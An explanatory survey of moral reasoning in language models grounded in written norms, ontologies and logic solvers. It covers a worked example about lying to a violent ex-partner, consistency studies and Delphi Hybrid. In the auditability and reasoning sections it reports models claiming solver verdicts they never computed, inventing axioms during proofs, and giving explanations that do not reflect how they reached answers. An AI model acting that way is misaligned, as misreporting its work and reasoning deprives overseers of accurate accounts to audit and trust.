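# Moral reasoning with language models grounded in ontologies, knowledge graphs and explicit norms

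## How a moral question can be routed through written norms

In norm-grounded moral reasoning, a language model answers moral questions with the help of explicit, readable norms. On its own, a language model produces moral judgements the way it produces any other text, from patterns learned in training, and nobody can inspect it to find the rule behind a particular answer. This is also true of Delphi, a model trained specifically on people's moral judgements. A norm-grounded system adds a part that people can read and edit, such as a list of principles, a logic program or a graph of values. The question or the model's draft answer has to pass through this part before the user receives a final answer.

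Builders of such systems hope that a question will get the same answer however someone phrases it, and that an outsider will be able to trace where the answer came from. But someone must first have written the relevant rule, and something, nowadays usually the language model itself, must recognise that a messy situation falls under it.

The idea is older than language models. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that act ethically, distinguish top-down systems, which start from explicit principles, from bottom-up systems, which learn from examples, and they also build hybrids. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. Top-down designers took a principle from moral philosophy, such as Kant's categorical imperative, and wrote it out in logic, rules or an ontology. *Adaptive reinforcement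 learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) lists poor adaptability among the drawbacks of this approach. Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, saw a clear advantage in symbolic rules, because engineers can in principle prove that the reasoning works as intended. They also conceded that moral rules are vague and often conflict, and that nobody has a complete formalisation of common-sense morality. One of the more ambitious attempts was Debellis's *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (2019). Students of the linguist Noam Chomsky had hypothesised that humans have an innate moral faculty comparable to the one for language, and Debellis modelled it in a standard ontology format, the Web Ontology Language (OWL). The model represents choices under the golden rule, utilitarianism and Moral Foundations Theory, and it encodes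 40 scenarios from the literature, including the trolley problem. Debellis reports that even stating what utilitarianism maximises was non-trivial, and also claims to resolve Hume's is-ought problem, which a data model seems unlikely to do. Debellis left the connection to AI agents for later versions. Someone had to encode each new case before such an ontology could be applied to it, and language models have since taken over that work.

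### The vocabulary

A norm is a statement of what people ought to, may or must not do, such as "keep your promises". Many datasets use a looser unit, the rule of thumb, which *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022) defines as a basic judgement about right and wrong that names an action and makes sense on its own. A norm base is a stored, readable collection of norms that a system consults when it judges an action. It can be as small as two lines, "keep your promises" and "do not lie".

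An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations allowed between them. *Data Overdose?* (2025) lists its usual components as classes, relationships and rules for how they interact. A moral ontology might specify that every promise has a maker, a recipient and a content, and that only persons make promises. A knowledge graph stores particular facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Dana, is a friend of, Mira). An ontology often serves as its schema, as *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) explains. Adding a fact means adding a triple, and *tmQM-RDF Dataset* (2026), a knowledge graph of metal compounds, also relies on this convenience. The format is a bit restrictive for ethics, because a promise involves two people and a content and so needs its own entry and several triples: (promise 1, made by, Dana),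 (promise 1, made to, Mira), (promise 1, content, secrecy).

A deontic rule states what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, usually under a condition, as in "Whoever makes a promise must keep it." Formalisation turns an ordinary sentence like this into a logical formula or program, such as *promised(X, P) → obligatory(X, P)*, where X stands for any person and P for whatever X promised. A solver is a program that derives conclusions from formulas by fixed rules. Given that formula and the fact *promised(dana, secrecy)*, it returns *obligatory(dana, secrecy)* on every run.

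### Before, during and after the model's answer

A system can use written norms at three points. In the simplest arrangement, it finds the norms relevant to a question before generation and adds them to the language model's prompt. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write down the cultural norms relevant to a request, then passed these to a separate 4-billion-parameter model that they left unchanged. They tested the pair on 483 queries from SafeWorld, a benchmark of culturally sensitive questions. The smaller model's answers reflected at least one of the benchmark's reference norms 76.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% when it answered without the supplied norms.

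Most of the gain in this experiment came from having a larger model spell out norms first, since the 9-billion-parameter model brought the figure to 72.7% without any special training. Stored norms do little good if the search retrieves the wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues instead retrieved the three closest norms from the training material and gave those to the smaller model, the figure dropped to 50.9% with one search method and 49.1% with another, slightly worse than with no help.

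A language model can ignore norms in its prompt, even when they are written in formal notation. *VERAFI* (2025), a financial system, puts logical formulas and their plain-language versions into the prompt as guidance, but the model still determines the final answer.

During reasoning, the work is divided more strictly, with the language model only translating and a solver deriving the verdict. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) is an influential version of this pattern. The model writes the facts, rules and query in a symbolic language, a solver computes the result, and a last step translates it back into English. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) applied the pattern to written policies. A language model turned each policy into a logic program once, in advance. For every new query, a second model filled in a form with the relevant facts,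 without seeing the policy, and the solver derived the answer. On airline baggage fees, three mid-sized models got 94% to 100% of the answers exactly right with this method, and a much smaller one got 61%. The same models never exceeded 38% when they had the policy in their prompt and answered by themselves. Baggage fees suit the method because they depend on undisputed facts, such as a suitcase's weight.

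When the rules are applied after generation, the model writes a draft, a language model extracts its claims, and a solver tests whether they are compatible with the formalised rules. The system can reject a draft that fails or send it back. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) distinguishes verifying a decision from verifying the explanation for it. A benefits office can correctly turn down an application while citing an irrelevant rule, and a check on the decision alone will miss that error. Checking drafts against stored rules also lets through any draft that contradicts none of them, however bad it is.

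### A worked example: lying to protect a friend

In an invented case, Mira has left a violent partner, Colin, and is staying at her sister's. Mira's friend Dana has promised her not to tell anyone. Colin asks Dana whether Mira is there. If Dana refuses to answer, Colin will know she is, so Dana says that Mira has left town. Someone then asks the system whether it is wrong to lie to a friend's violent ex-partner about where the friend is.

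The norm base has three rules and a ranking, all invented as well:

```
R1  lie(A)                             → forbidden(A)
R2  needed_to_keep_promise(A)          → obligatory(A)
R3  needed_to_prevent_serious_harm(A)  → obligatory(A)

Ranking: R3 beats R1, and R1 beats R2
```

So preventing serious harm outranks honesty, and honesty outranks promises, because otherwise people could license any lie by promising to tell it.

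Translation comes first. The language model turns the story into facts, with *a* standing for Dana's remark to Colin:

```
tells(a, dana, colin, mira_left_town)
believes_false(dana, mira_left_town)
wants_believed(dana, colin, mira_left_town)
promised(dana, mira, secrecy)
violent_towards(colin, mira)
only_way_to_hide_address(a)
```

The rules use the words "lie" and "serious harm", which don't appear in these facts, so rule matching derives them from the facts. Dana told Colin something she believes false and wants him to believe it, so *a* is a lie. Because *a* is the only way to keep the address secret, the promise requires it. Colin has been violent towards Mira and is looking for her, so *a* is also needed to prevent serious harm.

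All three rules apply, but R1 forbids the remark, while R2 and R3 require it. If the rules had no exceptions, this would be a contradiction in standard deontic logic, where an act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*, 2006), and classical logic lets a solver derive any conclusion from a contradiction. The rules therefore have to be defeasible, meaning that each holds by default and gives way to a stronger one. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a system built on this idea, in which a stronger reason overrides a weaker one without deleting it. Here R3 overrides R1. The verdict is that Dana's lie is obligatory, and the record of the derivation still contains the honesty rule and the reason it was overridden.

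### Four ways to get a different verdict

That answer depended on a rule that covered the danger to Mira, a correct translation, facts classified under the right terms, and a ranking that settled the conflict in a way most people could accept. If any of these fails, the verdict changes, usually without any sign of an error.

If R3 is deleted, the norm base has a coverage gap. The promise still counts in favor of the lie, but honesty outranks promises, so the solver concludes that the lie is forbidden and cannot detect that a consideration is missing. If the other two rules are deleted too, it derives nothing, and the designer must have decided beforehand whether no result means "permitted" or "ask a human". Gaps are hard to avoid even in ordinary regulations. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated programs do not cover the whole policy. On income tax, all four of their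 models scored exactly 31%, which suggests that the shared program limited the scores, not the models' reading of the cases. Morality is harder to cover, because some of it may never have been put into words. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), people cannot articulate their implicit moral norms, and these usually prevail when they conflict with explicit ones. If that is right, a norm base will tend to lack exactly the norms that people treat as beyond argument. Kai Spiekermann pointed out, at the seminar on which Fisher and colleagues report, that nobody expects a human being to carry a complete moral code either.

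Even with R3 restored, a translation error can lead to the wrong answer. If the language model drops the word "violent" and produces only *ex_partner(colin, mira)*, R3 no longer applies, honesty takes priority over the promise, and the solver again concludes, with a valid proof, that the lie is forbidden. Pan and colleagues guarantee faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. Their system repairs faulty formulas using the solver's error messages, but a program that omits "violent" runs without producing any. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) accordingly uses separate scores for how often the generated program runs and how often a program that runs gives the right answer.

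The second kind of failure is difficult to spot. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) calls a formalisation faithful if its axioms preserve the meaning of the original premises, and describes tests in which translation and proof were separate stages. GPT-5 made up axioms during the proof, which comparing the two stages can reveal. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a second language model acting as judge did not catch it.

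A translation can also fail by being too literal. Every reader assumes that Colin might hurt Mira if he found her, but the question put to the system doesn't state this, so a solver won't take it into account. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) measured how often readers rely on such unstated assumptions. They took 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements, in which earlier annotators had marked whether a statement followed from the text, and relabelled them by strict logic. In 71 of them, a statement that had been marked as following from the contract no longer did, because it needed an assumption that the contract left out.

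Matching is a separate step, and it can fail even when the translation is perfect. Suppose the facts correctly record that Colin shoved Mira twice last year. Whether that amounts to a threat of "serious harm" is a judgement, and it determines whether the lie is obligatory or forbidden. The term "lie" can also be hard to apply. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. In an example given there, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that they had a date the night before. She has misled John but has not lied. Now suppose that Colin is harmless, no promise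 is involved, and Dana puts him off with a similar remark. R1 would not forbid it. If the norm base instead contained the philosopher Bernard Gert's rule "do not deceive", in the sense given in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the remark would be forbidden, because that rule explicitly covers misleading people.

Probably the most serious limit on what a solver can contribute to ethics is that it can't make the judgement calls that many moral rules require. Nair and colleagues also tested their system on a workplace conduct policy, classifying situations as safe or unsafe. Accuracy was around 95% with or without the solver. Their explanation is that when a rule depends on a matter of opinion, the model makes the judgement while extracting the facts, and the solver only passes it on. Moral rules are full of terms like "harm" and "betrayal", which a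 solver can't handle as easily as "weighs over 23 kilos".

The answer also depends on how the rules are ranked. If R1 is ranked first, the solver forbids the lie, even though every rule is present and every fact is correct. Immanuel Kant defended this position in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He was replying to Benjamin Constant, who had objected that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible, and whose example was a murderer asking whether the friend he is hunting is hiding in our house. Kant held that one must answer truthfully. In the University of Oslo's *Kant and the supposed right to lie*, the philosopher Jens Timmermann summarises Kant's argument as being that a right to lie would undermine contractual rights and bring disaster on human society. Most people find the conclusion hard to accept, but logic does not rule it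 out, so whoever writes the norm base makes a moral choice when ranking the rules. Such choices come up often. For example, *The Moral Integrity Corpus* attaches four rules of thumb to a single remark about smoking marijuana for anxiety, including one that breaking the law is wrong and another that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works.

### Consistency and auditability

A system is consistent if its answers do not contradict one another and do not change when someone rewords, translates or repeats the question. In the lying case, "Is it wrong to lie to a friend's violent ex?" and "My mate's abusive ex wants to know where she is, can I make something up?" should get the same verdict. *SaGE* (2024) also requires a model to follow equivalent rules of thumb in similar scenarios, so matching verdicts reached for incompatible reasons do not count as consistent.

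Researchers often use a measure that mixes consistency with accuracy. Nair and colleagues reworded each query in six ways, for example with a frustrated tone or misleading context, and reported how many reworded queries the system answered correctly. On baggage fees, the best model scored 98% with the solver and 27% without. A system that gave the same wrong fee for a query and all six rewordings would score zero on this measure, even though it was perfectly consistent.

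A system is auditable if an outsider can see which norms and facts produced an answer, and if changing them changes the answer as predicted. Readable reasoning meets only the first condition. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, similarly requires that people can understand a model's intermediate steps and that altering a step carries through to the output. This is easy to test in Dana's case. Removing *violent_towards(colin, mira)* should change the verdict from obligatory to forbidden. If the verdict stays the same, the displayed derivation did not produce it.

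Wang and colleagues asked five language models to classify contract statements by running a solver on the formulas, then compared the models' reports with what the solver actually returned. All five sometimes reported verdicts the solver would not have given, without having done the formal reasoning, a failure the researchers call scope laundering. Models often scored higher when they only reported a solver's verdict than when the real solver decided. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 83.0% the first way and 74.5% the second. Choosing between the two set-ups on accuracy alone would therefore favour the one that cannot be audited.

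Neither property makes an answer morally right. With honesty at the top of the ranking, the system would give Mira away every time and in every language, and an auditor could follow each step and predict the effect of any change to the facts. The auditor gains a specific line to object to. A valid derivation guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the premises are true or the ranking decent. Even true premises are not quite enough, because people infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that logically sound conclusions can systematically lead readers to beliefs that the premises do not support. In the lying case, the system could correctly tell Dana that she is permitted to lie to Colin, because in standard deontic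 logic whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Dana could reasonably take that to mean that telling Colin the truth would be fine too.

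## How consistent language models are without a rule engine

A solver and a norm base are worth building only if the language model does worse without them. Researchers have tested unaided models by looking for contradictions between answers to similar questions, by asking the same question in several languages, and by comparing the reasons a model gives with the choice it makes. They mostly used small or older open models, so their results may overstate how inconsistent the best current models are.

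### Contradictions between answers

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) translated models' answers into modal logic, a logic of what must or may be the case, and looked for contradictions. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all small open models (7 to about 20 billion parameters) released in 2025 or earlier.

Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios, about lying to a mother with dementia, dividing a library budget, choosing between two hospital programmes, and dismissing a remorseful employee. They followed each scenario with an argument in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (by outcomes) or virtue ethics (by the character they express). The argument never named the theory, and the prompt always ended with "Is this morally correct?" With three arguments per theory, each model answered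 36 prompts. They compared two answers only if the model, scenario and theory were the same, which gives three pairs for each combination and 108 pairs in all.

In the dementia scenario, a dying woman wakes up terrified every morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One deontological prompt adds the argument that this violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another adds the argument that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Llama was noncommittal both times. It first answered that whether the choice was morally correct depended on the motivations and consequences, and then that it depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect her and on considering the long-term consequences.

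Software agents built on Google's Gemini models, together with human annotators, turned these answers into formulas. They first gave each claim a symbol, for example one for "a lie is told to provide comfort". Then they joined the symbols with logical connectives and operators: □ for what is necessarily so, ◇ for what is possibly so, and O for what is obligatory. Llama had also remarked that the lie may be compassionate but raises concerns about manipulation, and this became *lie → (◇compassionate ∧ □concerns)*. With words in place of the paper's abbreviations, the conclusions of the two answers became:

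```
Answer 1:  correct ↔ motives_and_consequences
Answer 2:  correct ↔ O(weigh_honesty_against_harm ∧ consider_long_term)
```

The last step was to compare the two formulas. The double arrow means "if and only if", so if both formulas hold, their right-hand sides must be both true or both false. Nokhiz and colleagues object that this equates a description of what the decision is based on with an obligation to weigh things up, and they count the two formulas as conflicting.

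Their results for individual scenarios add up to these totals:

| Conflicting pairs | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |
| All theories | 5 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 19 of 108 |

Nokhiz and colleagues highlight a conflict rate of 78%, which comes from the dementia scenario with deontological prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all 108 pairs, the rate is 18%. The averages they report for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and 14%, are too high, since their results for individual scenarios average 19% and 8%.

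### Conflicts that the conversion creates or hides

The conflict between Llama's two answers comes largely from translating "depends on" as "if and only if", which means something different. Even as written, the two formulas are consistent, because both hold if the choice is correct, motives and consequences are its basis, and the weighing is obligatory. A solver would have found no contradiction, but Nokhiz and colleagues don't report running one. The formulas also use the same symbol for the correctness of two different acts, since the first prompt asks whether the lie is correct and the second asks about telling the truth.

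All three of Llama's conflicts on these prompts have this form. Mistral's two are not formal contradictions either. In one, the first formula makes it obligatory to respect the mother's right to the truth, while the second makes telling the truth possibly obligatory under certain conditions, and both can be true. The remaining two conflicts, from GPT-OSS, are real disagreements about what Kantian ethics allows. In one answer a strict Kantian must forbid the lie, and in another Kantian ethics can permit it because the patient's autonomy is diminished. On the practical question, all three of GPT-OSS's answers favour sparing the mother. None of the nine pairs contains one answer that approves of the lie and another that condemns it, so the 78% does not measure how often models reverse their verdicts.

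The conversion to formulas also hides reversals. In the library scenario, a manager must either expand the busy branches or spread the money evenly across smaller ones. One deontological prompt described even distribution as fair, and Llama's answer was that favouring the busy branches was more defensible. Another described expanding only the busy branches as discrimination, and Llama's answer was to recommend even distribution. A manager who asked both questions would get opposite advice, yet the study records no conflict for any model on this scenario with deontological prompts. The formulas made from Llama's two answers are compatible, because the first says that favouring the busy branches is more defensible than even distribution, and the second says only that even distribution is justifiable.

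Conflicts can also disappear because of the choice of symbols. With utilitarian prompts about the dementia case, GPT-OSS balanced principles such as autonomy and the avoidance of harm in all three answers, then left room for the lie in one and rejected it in the other two. The study counts only one of the two clashes, because the conversion used the same symbol for "balancing the principles" in two answers and a different one in the third, so the third answer clashed with neither of the others. Even the clash it counts required the analysts to treat "morally problematic" as equivalent to "forbidden". Elsewhere they turned a policy that Llama had called justifiable and morally correct into a strict obligation, which automatically put it in conflict with any alternative that Llama also considered justifiable.

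The count excludes GPT-OSS's most striking reversal. The model defended the lie when the prompts were about duty, and twice rejected it when they were about happiness. The researchers compare answers only within one theory because they expect different theories to disagree. They also present two of Llama's answers about the remorseful employee as a worked example of inconsistency under virtue ethics, but their results show no conflict for Llama on that scenario.

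So neither 78% nor 18% is a reliable estimate of how often these models contradict themselves. The library answers show that a small model sometimes does, although suggestibility may be part of the explanation. Each prompt makes a different argument rather than just rewording the others, and Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may contain unintended cues. They also acknowledge that converting hedged answers into logic can lose nuance. Any system in which a language model writes formulas for a solver has to do a similar conversion, usually without human annotators.

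### The language of the question

Two people can also ask the same question in different languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models have 2 to 70 billion parameters, and a later revision of the paper covers some from 2026, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The researchers machine-translated two English collections of moral questions and one Chinese collection into the other languages. They also used a fourth collection, UniMoral, whose scenarios and judgements came from native speakers of each language.

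On the questions originally in English, the models' verdicts in Spanish, Russian and Chinese were the closest to their English ones, differing in 18%, 20% and 21% of cases respectively. On the questions originally in Chinese, the Chinese and English verdicts differed in 18% of cases.

In one item, the model had to decide whether someone had a reasonable excuse for no longer exercising with a trainer, namely that the trainer was taking a break after overworking. The model accepted the excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but rejected it in Arabic on the grounds that a trainer who can no longer train effectively is not worth continuing with. In Hindi it gave no verdict that the researchers' software could read. In Russian it accepted the excuse for an odd reason, that breaks caused by overload may be a sign that the trainer is inefficient.

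Mistranslation could account for some of the disagreement. Farid and colleagues converted a sample of scenarios into numerical representations of their meaning and found that translations of the same scenario lay close together. That rules out gross errors, but a change of tone too small for this test to detect might still change a moral judgement. UniMoral avoids translation, and the gaps between languages there are large. On F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores measure agreement with local judges on 194 local scenarios per language. They show that the models are less reliable in Hindi than in English, but not whether the models answer the same question differently in the two languages.

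Larger models did not consistently close the gap. In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 to 27 billion parameters helped most in Arabic and Hindi, where the small model was weak. In the Gemma 4 family, the 26-billion-parameter model did worse in those two languages than some of the smaller models.

A solver could remove part of this problem, because it derives the same verdict from the same formulas whatever language the question came in. But the language model would still have to extract the facts from the Arabic or Hindi text, and the Arabic answer about the trainer went wrong at that step. It treated her exhaustion as a reason to drop her, when it was the reason for the break.

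### Reasons that may not drive the verdict

Farid and colleagues found that explanations varied less across languages than verdicts did. They used a language model to label the ethical theories behind the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, their best-performing model. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was. If similar reasoning accompanies different verdicts, something other than the stated reasoning may determine the verdicts.

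Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, examined the relation between reasons and choices more directly. They tested 13 models, including larger and better-known ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, although none was released in 2026. They used six classic dilemmas, including one in which Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. They asked the models to answer directly, with step-by-step reasoning, or in the role of a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses.

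Language models acting as judges then sorted the responses by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at Stage 1 want to avoid punishment, people at Stage 4 uphold laws and social rules, and people at Stage 6 appeal to universal principles. The judges put 86% of the responses at Stages 5 and 6 and 10% at Stage 4. Kasat and colleagues expect about 20% of human answers to be at Stages 5 and 6 and about half at Stage 4. Prompt style did not significantly affect the stage.

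Kasat and colleagues next compared the models' reasons with the actions they chose. Overall, the two matched fairly well, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.61. But some models repeatedly gave high-stage reasons for actions that fitted Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch the researchers call "moral decoupling". For example, a model might appeal to the supreme value of human life and then advise Heinz to respect the law and not steal the drug. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained specifically for reasoning. If that pattern continues, newer reasoning models may show an even smaller gap.

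However, the measure is questionable. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. A person can refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights, so the theory doesn't determine which stage the refusal itself belongs to. The judges were also language models with much the same training as the models they judged. Kasat and colleagues concede that the highest stages closely resemble what that training rewards, and that their results can't prove what causes the mismatch.

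A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choice is a concern for auditing, but a match doesn't show that the reasons led to the choice, because the model could select an answer first and then generate reasons to fit it. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this kind of behavior. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent what caused a model's answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often gave reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

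Suppose an unaided model defends Dana's lie to Colin by saying that preventing serious harm outranks honesty. If the model was responding to the word "friend" or to the question's sympathetic wording, it may defend the lie even when Colin is no longer violent. An auditor can test this by changing the story and asking again, but has to do so for every case because the model's explanation doesn't predict its verdicts. With a solver, the auditor only has to check whether the model extracted the facts correctly.

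### Moral structure in the prompt, without a solver

A prompt can supply some of the structure that a norm base would. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested how well this works on 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The questions came from four datasets, including UniMoral, and each had two possible answers, such as supporting or opposing an action.

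The simplest prompt asked only for the verdict. A second asked the model to write out its reasoning first, without saying what kind. A third family of prompts combined a value system with an ethical theory. These prompts drew on four value systems, including Moral Foundations Theory and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values, and eight theories, including deontology, utilitarianism and care ethics, which centres on empathy and on duties within relationships. The last family prescribed a way of thinking without naming any values. The model had to go step by step, weigh harms against benefits, consider everyone affected, imagine alternatives, focus on consequences, or reason from first principles, deriving the verdict from basic premises and definitions.

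Chakraborty and colleagues first tried all 32 combinations of values and theories on two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and the somewhat larger Mistral-Nemo. Schwartz's values with care ethics did best, with an average accuracy of 62.7%. Moral Foundations Theory with deontology reached 62.3%. Accuracy varied by six or seven points around both averages, so the ranking means little. Among the ways of thinking, first principles came out on top. The researchers then ran the two winners on all 12 models and estimated the gain over asking for a bare verdict, adjusting for the model and the dataset:

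| Prompt | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first, no guidance | 3.6 points |
| Schwartz's values with care ethics | 3.7 points |
| First principles | 7.3 points |

Spelling out ten values and an ethical theory therefore raised the score by about a tenth of a point more than asking the model to reason first. That combination was the best of 32, and the researchers selected it using the same four datasets. The prompt that helped most leaves the model to come up with its own premises. This makes its reasoning harder to audit, because the premises can differ from one question to the next and nobody has approved them in advance.

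Chakraborty and colleagues also take the fact that their regression explains 92% of the variation in accuracy as confirmation that the structure of the prompt is central. But the regression includes the identity of the model and the dataset, which could account for most of that figure. They write in the introduction that small and medium-sized models gain the most, but in the analysis that larger ones do. They also describe the answers as more consistent, but their figures are for accuracy and how much it varies between datasets, not for whether a model gives the same verdict when a question is reworded.

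They then tried to transfer the better reasoning to a small model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Mistral Large with 123 billion served as teachers. They answered moral questions using the structured prompts, and the researchers filtered the results and trained Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to reproduce both the reasoning and the verdict. The training objective had two parts:

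*L_total = L_distill + λ · L_consistency*

The first term penalises the student for giving low probability to each word of the teacher's answer. The second, weighted by λ, penalises differences in meaning between the student's reasoning and the teacher's. "Consistency" here means agreement with the teacher. The student improved on all three datasets in this test, most with first-principles reasoning, and closed much of the gap with the larger models.

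This improves a small model's answers with little compute, and Chakraborty and colleagues say that the result remains interpretable. The model does still produce readable reasoning, but it learned that reasoning by imitation, so the doubts about whether stated reasons drive the verdict apply fully. Any norms it picked up are now in its weights, where nobody can edit them one at a time.

Structured prompts are the fair comparison for any system with a rule engine. Such a system usually has the language model read the relevant norms, pick out the facts and deal with them one by one before the solver starts. If its designers compare it only with a bare request for a verdict, they credit the solver with gains that a better prompt could have delivered with little extra effort, perhaps as much as seven points on these older models. In a fair test, the same backbone model works through the same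 norms in writing, with only the solver removed. Designers of systems that construct proofs often use step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting as their baseline for this reason.

Nair and colleagues came close to such a test, and the solver's large advantage on baggage fees almost disappeared on workplace conduct, which is more like ethics. A rule engine may well be no more accurate than a good prompt on moral questions. The reasons to use one would then have to be consistency and auditability, which accuracy scores do not measure.

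## Ten common-morality rules combined with a trained moral judge

Delphi Hybrid adds ten written moral principles to Delphi, the model trained on people's moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the hybrid in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They built it because Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make, such as answering that performing genocide was okay "if it creates jobs". The hybrid puts a question to Delphi in several forms, derives further verdicts from the principles, and resolves conflicts among the verdicts by solving an optimisation problem.

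### Delphi and its training data

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021 with a public website, where people entered more than four million queries. The model has 11 billion parameters and builds on Google's T5 language model. A user enters a short description such as "ignoring a phone call", and Delphi returns a label (positive, neutral or negative) and a short judgement, such as "it is rude".

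Delphi's training examples came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. These judgements shaped the model's weights during training, but Delphi does not retrieve them when it answers, and nobody can look up which of them produced a given verdict.

The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many separate judgements people made. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2022), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues list about 1.45 million examples from one dataset, Social Chemistry, which contains 292,000 rules of thumb. They created the additional examples by attaching situations to actions, turning statements into questions, negating rules and varying the grammar. Many of the situations came from online forums such as Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. The judgements came from crowdworkers, mostly white and educated Americans.

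On new examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, which had not been trained on the Norm Bank, agreed 79.5% of the time. Both models are now long out of date. The comparison also favoured Delphi, because the test questions came from the same collection as its training data.

Delphi was less reliable elsewhere. It rated practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it standard psychological questionnaires. It rejected every statement that a greater good can justify harming someone, yet it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar onto one worker to save five. It disagreed both that an action conforming to tradition "can never be wrong" and that such an action "may be wrong". Overall, its answers resembled those of young, liberal, highly educated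 Westerners, who had probably supplied most of the labels.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups in sentences like "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3% of the about 8,000 sentences, and with 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some errors may reflect how the world is rather than how Delphi's training data implied it should be.

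As a first remedy, the researchers had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,000 queries from the public website, many about race, gender or religion, and trained a new version, Delphi+, on the results. The error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, although for religious groups it rose from 0.2% to 0.4%. Delphi+ still has no written rules that anyone could inspect or correct, so the researchers tried to supply some in Delphi Hybrid.

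### From a sentence to a graph of verdicts

The hybrid first rewords the question and splits it into parts. In the paper's example, "shooting a bear to save your child", GPT-3 writes paraphrases such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and a filter removes those that do not mean the same thing. A parser splits the original sentence into a main event, "shooting a bear", and a secondary event, "save your child". Delphi then judges the original sentence, the paraphrases and the parts separately.

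More verdicts come from the principles, which Jiang and colleagues based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert. Gert wanted to describe the morality that thoughtful people already use rather than invent a new one. His theory has ten rules: do not kill, do not cause pain, do not disable, do not deprive of freedom, do not deprive of pleasure, do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat, obey the law, and do your duty. Gert allows someone to break a rule if an impartial, rational person could accept everyone knowing that violations of that kind are allowed.

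Delphi Hybrid matches rules in two steps. First, a separate model called COMET, trained on 1.33 million items of commonsense knowledge, generates short inferences about the event, such as what the person wanted or how others see them. It generates up to 55 inferences per event, five for each of 11 types. For the bear, examples include "kills a bear", "to protect yourself" and "brave".

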